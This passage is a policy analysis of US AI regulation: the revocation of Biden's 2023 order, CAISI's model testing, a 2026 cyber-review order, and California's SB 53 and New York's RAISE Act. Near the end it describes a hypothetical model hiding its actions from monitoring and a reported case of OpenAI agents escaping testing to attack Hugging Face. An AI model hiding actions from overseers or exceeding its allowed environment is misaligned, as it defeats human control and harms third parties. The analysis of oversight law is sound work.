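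By July 2024 Andreessen was describing the order as the start of an "OPEC of AI". Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported Andreessen's claim that Biden officials said at a meeting that they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had done with nuclear physics. Andreessen is the only source for that account. He also overstated the order, which required large developers to submit reports but did not restrict who could build a model. Three academics, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, examined its effects on open models in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. They judged it good news on paper but warned that much depended on the details.

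The investors had influence. Fortune reported that they discussed the repeal proposal with Trump at a dinner. That month, JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, told a Senate hearing that early regulation could entrench large technology companies. TIME quoted Trump as saying that California's "tech guys" had given his campaign $12 million. But the dates rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because Trump made his pledge 12 days before Horowitz announced any political spending and more than seven months before the endorsement. AI was also only one of the investors' three grievances, along with taxes and cryptocurrency, and Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains "the final straw".

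General hostility to regulation explains more of the timing. Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed the order, and by 21 October he and Horowitz were promoting it in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023). Chilson sorted the order into "the good/OK, the bad, and the ugly" on the day it came out, working only from a press release, in a post that Americans for Prosperity reproduced. R Street published a long objection the same day, under a title about putting AI in a "regulatory cage". These critics were reacting to the order, but they already had their arguments.

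The dispute over speech also began before the order. Republicans had complained for years that federal officials and technology companies were suppressing conservative opinions, and at the hearing Mace brought up the FBI's handling of stories about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the president's son. Biden's order gave such critics wording they could cite, since its opening section lists disinformation among the harms AI could make worse. But Trump directed his accusation in Iowa at the Homeland Security Department, and he could have made it without the order.

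California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, came too late to explain the pledge. It may have hardened the investors' opposition. Horowitz's firm, a16z (2024), wrote to the bill's sponsor on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's lead, but Republicans had already adopted their platform by then. The bill also divided Trump's supporters. Elon Musk backed it and became one of Trump's closest advisers, and Fortune (2024) reported in December that this made federal policy harder to predict. The Washington Times (2024) reported after the election that Americans for Responsible Innovation had gathered signatures to have Musk appointed as the president's adviser on AI.

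### What happened to policies with a different legal basis

If the order's form caused the backlash, Republicans should have objected less to AI policies that did not depend on the order. They did so only sometimes. The Trump administration kept the testing institute, which Commerce had set up under older powers, but dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which rested on export-control law.

The objection to alleged ideology in AI also spread well beyond the order. In July 2025, six months after the revocation, Trump signed an order requiring AI companies that sell to the government to strip "ideological agendas" from their models, Michigan Public (2025) reported. At the same time, the White House planned to revise Biden-era safety guidelines, mainly NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed his order. In December 2025 Trump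 signed an order against state AI laws, citing a ban on algorithmic discrimination passed by Colorado's legislature as an example of forcing ideology into AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026).

In the December order, Trump also told the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that compel companies to disclose or report information in ways that would violate the Constitution, according to Axios. No state had used the Defense Production Act, so officials must have had other reasons to dislike reporting duties. They may have believed that companies have a free-speech right not to disclose, or simply wanted less regulation.

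The order's provisions that critics had praised or mostly ignored fared best. Mace and Chilson had approved of rules for the government's own use of AI, and OMB kept many of them. Mandatory reporting drew the heaviest legal criticism and did not survive. The new administration also removed the sections on discrimination and workers, which the platform presumably meant by "Radical Leftwing ideas". On this evidence, how a provision fared in 2025 depended more on its subject than on its legal form. The comparison is limited because mandatory reporting, the most contested subject, also had the weakest legal basis.

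### Provoking opponents or giving them a target

Thierer's claim about Congress is weaker than his claim about politics. R Street itself wrote on 30 October 2023, in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, that comprehensive AI legislation looked unlikely in the near term despite intense interest. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reversed the causation in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, writing that Biden relied on executive powers because Congress could not agree. Schumer's forums continued after the signing, and at one on 6 December 2023, Martin Casado, a partner at Horowitz's firm, warned senators against AI "doomerism" in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado*. Congress passed few laws of any kind that year. Connolly complained at the March hearing that it had enacted 31, half of them to name post offices.

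The order may still have made a narrower compromise harder to reach. Cruz's amendments to the bill on the testing institute came about three weeks after Republicans condemned the order in their platform, but the bill already had Republican sponsors.

The claim that the order politicized AI has better support, mainly from the state attorneys general. They objected mostly to Biden's method, and they asked the administration to work with Congress and the states on bipartisan solutions. If the order had not invoked the Defense Production Act, they would have had little reason to write, so it probably did create opposition among them. The order also gave every later critic a single document to promise to repeal, which separate agency projects would not have done.

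The legal campaign against the order probably did not produce Trump's pledge to cancel it, though it may well have made the pledge easier to keep. Trump made the pledge two months before the attorneys general wrote their letter, and he tied the order to an existing complaint about censorship. He does not seem to have cared much about the details. He mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, when talking about the electricity it would need. The timing is not conclusive, since a candidate may give one reason in public and hear others from donors or advisers.

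Later events also count against the idea that the order turned Republicans as a group against AI rules. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, after state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties opposed the effort, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In December the attorneys general of Utah and Tennessee, two of the states that had signed the 2024 letter, joined a bipartisan group defending state AI laws against federal regulators, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. By then Republicans were split. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) described conservative populists and Republican governors who saw the White House's draft order against state AI laws as a giveaway to AI companies. Some of them cared more about defending state powers than about AI safety, but they had not concluded that AI regulation was a Democratic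 cause.

In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing ahead on powerful AI, according to TIME. The group's wording may have raised those figures, but eight months of campaigning against the order had not produced a visible gap between the parties' voters on that question.

### Whether a narrower order would have lasted

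A narrower order would have given critics fewer targets. The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas would have been harder to make without the sections on civil rights and labor, and the attorneys general would have lost their main argument if the order had not invoked the Defense Production Act. One narrower order did survive a change of party. In December 2020, weeks before leaving office, Trump signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in the federal government, and Fortune noted that its policies carried over into the Biden administration. But it concerned only the government's own use of AI, and Trump signed it two years before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue.

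Biden's order on AI infrastructure is a closer comparison. He signed it on 14 January 2025 to speed up the building of data centers, an aim that Trump shared. The industry group NetChoice, which wanted the 2023 order repealed, welcomed this one's intentions as a change from earlier orders that "restricted AI development", but in *Good Intentions, Bad Execution* it objected to what it called "politically-motivated mandates". Trump left the order out of his bulk revocation of 20 January, then revoked it in July when he issued his own data center order with the same aim. He would probably have revoked a narrow safety order too, and continued some of its testing work under a new name in an order of his own.

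Dropping the Defense Production Act would also have weakened the order. A source at a technology trade association told Defense One that repealing the order would probably be "inconsequential", except for the reporting requirements under that law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, most of the leading companies had separately agreed to share safety-testing information with governments voluntarily. An order that only asked for reports would have given opponents less to attack, but it would have added little to what most of the companies had already promised.

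Mehra thought a president could lawfully use the act to keep a binding requirement if the order had a concrete connection to national defense, dealt with specific and identifiable threats, and required only measures tied to tangible defense needs. For example, an order could make developers test whether their models could counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. She also expected courts to defer to a president who made companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would have answered much of the attorneys general's complaint, but it would have covered less than section 4.2, which applied to dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to evade human control, whether or not a foreign government was involved.

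## What executive action leaves behind after it is revoked

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and about three quarters have never been revoked. Revoking an order cannot undo everything it has done, because agencies may already have spent money, hired people or given property away. Biden's successor revoked his AI order after 448 days, so its worth depends on what it achieved in that time and what remained afterward.

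### Why some orders last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time, given that it has not happened yet. The method suits executive orders because many are still in force when the data end. Thrower combined features fixed at signing with political conditions that changed over an order's life.

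Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* summarizes Thrower's work as finding that four things matter most to how long an executive order lasts: the political costs facing the president who signed it, whether that president was aligned with Congress, whether the current president is aligned with the one who signed, and how firmly a statute supports the order. Thrower also found that orders last longer when a president signs them under divided government. She attributes this to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives opponents less reason to revoke them later.

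Biden signed his AI order while Republicans held the House, so by that measure it should have lasted longer than most. Two of the other predictors suggested it would end sooner, since his successor came from the opposing party and critics disputed whether the Defense Production Act supported section 4.2.

Some orders have effects that are hard to reverse, such as selling land, moving equipment, releasing secrets or assigning staff to a task, so a successor gains less by revoking them. Presidents have revoked about 21% of such orders, compared with 30% of the rest. In 2015, for example, President Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles that the military had lent to local police. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but by then the government had scrapped much of the equipment, and soldiers in Michigan had destroyed some of the vehicles in target practice.

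Most of Biden's AI order had no effects that would outlast its revocation, because it asked agencies for reports, guidelines and plans, which a successor can ignore or rewrite. The survival rate for all executive orders is a poor guide to this one, since it includes many that no later president had reason to revoke.

### A model of when an order survives

Foster set out to explain why some policies survive even when a successor is determined to end them. The Obama Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal cannabis law in states that had legalized the drug. Attorney General Jeff Sessions, a well-known opponent of legalization, rescinded those memos in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear sign that federal enforcement had resumed. By contrast, presidents have revoked or reinstated a rule denying US funds to foreign groups that facilitate abortion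 each time the White House has changed parties.

His model has five players: Congress, a first president, a second president, and two interest groups, one that wants to pull policy left and one that wants to pull it right. Policy is a point on a line and starts at zero. The first president wants to move it left. Congress and the second president prefer the same policy, which is to the right of the leftmost point the first president could reach alone.

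The game has two stages. In the first, both groups spend their resources to influence the politicians. Congress then decides whether to pass a law, and the president decides whether to sign it. If there is no law, the president can act alone, but can move policy only a fixed distance from where it started. In the second stage, a second president takes office and everyone repeats these steps, starting from the policy the first stage produced.

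Let L and R be the starting strengths of the left and right groups, c the position of Congress, and d the furthest a president can move policy alone. Congress passes a law only if L is greater than R + c + d. A weaker left group has to settle for an order. The order then changes the groups themselves, because a policy that favors one group can bring it money, members or public support and cost its rival the same. Foster calls the strength of this feedback β. In the simple version he uses for illustration, his equations imply that an order at the president's limit survives when

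β > (c + d + R − L) / 2d

The numerator is how far the left group fell short of winning a law. The weaker the group was at the start, the more the order has to strengthen it. Foster's condition for survival is demanding, since the second government has to end up even further left than the order did.

In his illustration, c is 1, d is 0.5 and R is 2, so the left group needs a strength above 3.5 to win a law. Suppose its strength is 2.5. Without feedback, the second government moves policy to 0.5, to the right of where it began, but the order survives once β exceeds 1.

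Foster also considers negative feedback, where a policy provokes a backlash that strengthens its opponents. An order cannot survive such a backlash, and a group that expects one may prefer not to ask for the order. Green-Lowe's complaint about the 2023 order is this kind of argument.

The model may also explain why orders look more fragile than laws. Groups too weak to get a law passed turn to the president, and they are often still too weak to defend the order when the next president takes office. An order's legal form may add to its fragility, but some of the fragility comes from its supporters' existing weakness. This fits AI policy in 2023, when advocates could not get a binding law on the most capable models passed. Biden's order also did little to strengthen its supporters. It created some work for testers and officials, but no industry depended on it for profits the way legal cannabis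 sellers depended on the Justice Department's restraint.

### What outlived the 2023 order

The testing institute, now called CAISI, is the most visible survivor, and the practice of testing models before release has continued with it. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models available for such tests since 2024, when Biden's order was still in force. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

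The new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do related research, according to the agency's press release, quoted in Goldman's Fortune article *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). CAISI said it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a large number for a small office, but the count doesn't show how deep each test went or whether a company changed anything as a result.

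Funding also survived the revocation. Goldman reported that in January 2026 Congress approved $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and up to $10 million to expand CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still judged CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review every model companies might send it, noting that developers had released six models in a recent three-month period.

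The center had more trouble keeping its leaders. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, lost the job of running CAISI within days of getting it. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him at the end of April.

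It is uncertain how much credit the 2023 order deserves for this. The order gave the institute tasks and gave companies a reason to take the institute seriously, but a Commerce Secretary could have started the same voluntary testing without the order. The mandatory reports did depend on the order, and they ended when it was revoked.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how federal agencies and private companies rushed to join them, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5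 Cyber, which it also offered first to a select group of users.

The White House started to discuss government review of new models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that companies should release such models only after somebody had proven them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. Officials drafted a much milder order that would let companies choose whether to show their models to the government.

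Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

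Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in his movement had asked him to make testing mandatory. Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who wanted Trump to sign the order.

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The maximum period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

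Sean Cooksey, a BGR executive who had been Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". He seems right about the text, but the episode shows that little protected the policy, since a single adviser outside the government could delay it for almost two weeks.

### What the June 2026 order contains

Much of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the government's own defenses. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the security of federal networks and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also called for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where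 appropriate.

Section 3 sets up the testing program. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how good models are at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together.

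Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models, a clause already in the May draft. A company can decline to take part, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that it cannot refuse the label. Officials may or may not tell the company about their assessment. CAISI does not appear in the order, and the agencies only have to consult its parent body, NIST, through the Commerce Secretary.

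| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Commerce wrote better criteria | Above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| Main risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Role of companies | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government early access |
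| Legal basis for company duties | Defense Production Act | None, because participation is voluntary |
| Lead on company models | Commerce | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security |

### Whether the two approaches are the same

Goldman wrote in May that the administration was considering "broadly similar policies" to those it had criticized under Biden. The policies under consideration most resemble the voluntary testing that began in 2024. In both cases, companies give government testers access to unreleased models, though no law requires it. Biden's reporting rule was different because it used a statute to demand information from companies and did not ask for the models themselves.

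CSIS concluded that the June order might change little in practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Transformer considered the order a watershed, because opponents of regulation had assumed that models would never become dangerous enough to need regulating. It expected the government to need a similar program for biological risks, and noted that the order did not settle what would happen if testers found a model unacceptably dangerous.

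The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* goes further and calls the June order a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's. It argues that a future mandatory system would need the order's benchmark to tell when a model had become dangerous. Testing what a model can do is a better measure than the computing power used to train it, and Biden's order treated its own computing threshold as temporary. But the new benchmark covers only one kind of risk, and outsiders cannot check it. The order is also as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

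Some lawyers thought the clause against licensing made little difference. The law and policy journal Just Security argued that the administration could not have created a mandatory permit system without a statute anyway, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, pointed out that the clause did not mention export controls, which the government already had the legal power to impose. It added that a model with advanced cyber capabilities was a strong candidate for such controls.

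### How officials have carried it out

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. The public lost access altogether, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

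Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said his company was working toward a general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. The Center for American Progress argued that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepted that the controls on Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. It objected mainly that one president could decide such cases in secret.

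Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks, so there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". In the same remarks, carried by PYMNTS, he called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve. CAISI's evaluations show that some preparation had taken place. But the center had no formal part in deciding which models the new program would cover, so its experience may have made little difference.

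The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and the June order did not require them to. Companies outside the meetings did not know the rules, and allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

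The secrecy drew objections from critics who seldom agree. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that nobody outside the process would learn the criteria or the reasoning behind a decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right asked in September for the framework to be published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

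CAISI became less open over the same months. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' version of the AP story, *AP sources* (2026), uses a new name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

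Government testing has continued for almost two years since the 2023 order was revoked, but the public now learns less from it. Advocates who mainly wanted officials to see dangerous models early could count this as a success, but those who wanted outsiders to be able to check both companies and the government could not.

### A break-even calculation

A simple way to estimate a short-lived order's net value is to multiply its yearly benefit by the years it was in force, add the value of what it left behind, and subtract the chance that it caused a backlash times the harm from that backlash. Biden's order was in force for 1.23 years.

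Every other number here is an assumption, chosen only to show how the sum works. Suppose the order produced 10 units of benefit a year and left behind something worth 5. Suppose also that it had a 25% chance of causing a backlash that cost 40 units, perhaps by delaying a stronger law for a year. Then:

10 × 1.23 + 5 − 0.25 × 40 = 7.3

On these assumptions, the order was worth having. It would break even if the chance of backlash were about 43%, which is the total benefit divided by the harm from a backlash (17.3 / 40). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

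| Assumptions | Yearly benefit | Value left behind | Cost of backlash | Break-even chance of backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 40 | 43% |
| Nothing left behind | 10 | 0 | 40 | 31% |
| Larger legacy | 10 | 20 | 40 | 81% |
| Weaker order | 2 | 5 | 40 | 19% |
| Law delayed for two years | 10 | 5 | 80 | 22% |

The chance of backlash should include only opposition that the order itself caused. Trump's pledge to cancel it grew mostly out of older complaints about censorship, so a fairly low figure seems right. Delaying a law also does little harm if, as seems likely, Congress was not going to pass a binding one anyway. But Commerce never finished the rule for regular reports, so the yearly benefit may have been closer to 2 than to 10.

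The value of what Biden's policies left behind is the hardest to estimate. If Mythos would have led any administration to test models, as Transformer's argument implies, Biden's policies could have left at most a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the government already had a testing center, working relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI, and some experience evaluating unreleased models. Two months later Trump gave the central decision to the NSA, which may have made that head start much less valuable.

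## The case for passing laws in the states first

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his own authority, but he cannot revoke a statute passed by the California or New York legislature. Many advocates therefore wanted to pass laws in the states first.

A few large states can also reach every major developer. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), so a company would lose a great deal by leaving all three. It would also gain little from running separate safety procedures for customers elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

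Advocates also hoped that a working state law would give Congress something to copy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose what they know produces evidence for better rules later, including federal ones.

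### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster, sponsored it. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account took the supporters' side. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after the bill's backers took account of the company's feedback.

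Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, thought the bill tried to do too much, as he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. It would have made developers of large models liable for certain harms, although supporters said it only clarified existing liability. It would also have required data centers to check their customers' identities, created a safety-auditing industry with a regulator to oversee it, protected whistleblowers and started a public computing cluster. Ball said the data center rule would have been a major measure by itself, yet hardly anyone had debated it.

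Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. Astral Codex Ten rejected this explanation and attributed the veto to wealthy technology investors close to the governor. The law Newsom signed a year later gives that suspicion some support, because it also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of developers.

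Newsom had also written that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. On the day of the veto he named a group of advisers, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill. A state working group later recommended the approach that Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and officials check the companies' claims about those practices.

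Ball had advised advocates to split SB 1047 into smaller bills on subjects such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered transparency and whistleblowers. He dropped the liability rules, the data center checks, and the auditors and their regulator. The computing cluster remained only as a plan that depends on future funding. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three sponsors, and two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, came from much the same coalition that backed SB 1047.

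The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Legislators were about as divided over this narrow bill as they had been over the broad one, but Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 because its content was narrower.

### What the two laws require

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced most of the act with wording from California's law, so the two laws now share nearly all their definitions.

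The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Biden's order used the same threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

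The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it protects unreleased model weights, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the framework, but it does require the developer to follow what it published. The developer can change the framework, and even drop commitments, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

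"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

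When a frontier developer releases a new model, it has to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

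Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts too, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

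| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
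| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General |

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal officials or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

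AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists employee protections among the New York provisions, but the amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains none.

New York went further than California in other ways. Large developers must file a statement every two years naming their main owners and contacts, and must share the cost of the new office. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. It can also write regulations and consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only legislators can adopt them.

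In both states the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report incidents but would face no fine under either act for failing to do so.

### One incident, two states

Suppose a developer had $10 billion in revenue in 2026. At 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, its engineers confirm that a model the company uses to write code has been hiding its actions from the monitoring system. Nobody was testing for this behavior or has been hurt by it, but the company accepts that it makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

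The developer must report to the New York office by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If its engineers already had good reason on 27 February to believe an incident had happened, the New York deadline would be 2 March. Both states require the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If the model also posed an imminent danger to someone's life, the company would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. If it materially changed its framework in response, it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

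If the company reports to neither state, it could owe at most $1 million in California and $1 million in New York for the two missing reports, a total of 0.02% of its revenue.

| Missing reports in both states | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | $2 million | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| After an earlier violation in New York | $4 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
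| First violation, with New York's original fines | $11 million | 2.2% | 0.11% |

A court could count several violations at once, for example if the company had also broken its framework and lied about it. Fines for three violations in each state would total at most $10 million, or 0.1% of this company's revenue. That is too little to change the plans of a company that expects to earn billions from a model. The fines matter more as a way to get a violation into court, where customers, investors and legislators would hear about it.

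### The first year of enforcement

By 5 December 2026, SB 53 had been law for 432 days, 16 fewer than Biden's order lasted, and its duties had applied for only 11 months. But it had survived under a president who opposed state AI laws and wanted to override them, which Biden's order could not have done.

Outsiders know little about how well it has worked. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues were still discussing basic questions in November 2026, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

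The most serious case so far relies on older laws. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted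 messages.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case, because the state can use the unfair competition law against business practices that violate other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored its own internal policies, and SB 53 forbids similar conduct when it concerns catastrophic risk or a published framework. The older laws also allow a court to order changes at the company, as Bonta has requested, while SB 53 provides only for fines for violations like these.

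The attack also exposes a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out by itself counts as a catastrophe only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or dozens of casualties, and this one seems to have fallen far short of both thresholds. OpenAI might have had to report it under the clause on deceiving the developer, but its lawyers could argue that escaping a test environment is not deception. Officials might therefore not have learned of one of the clearest warnings of the year through a law meant to alert them early. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

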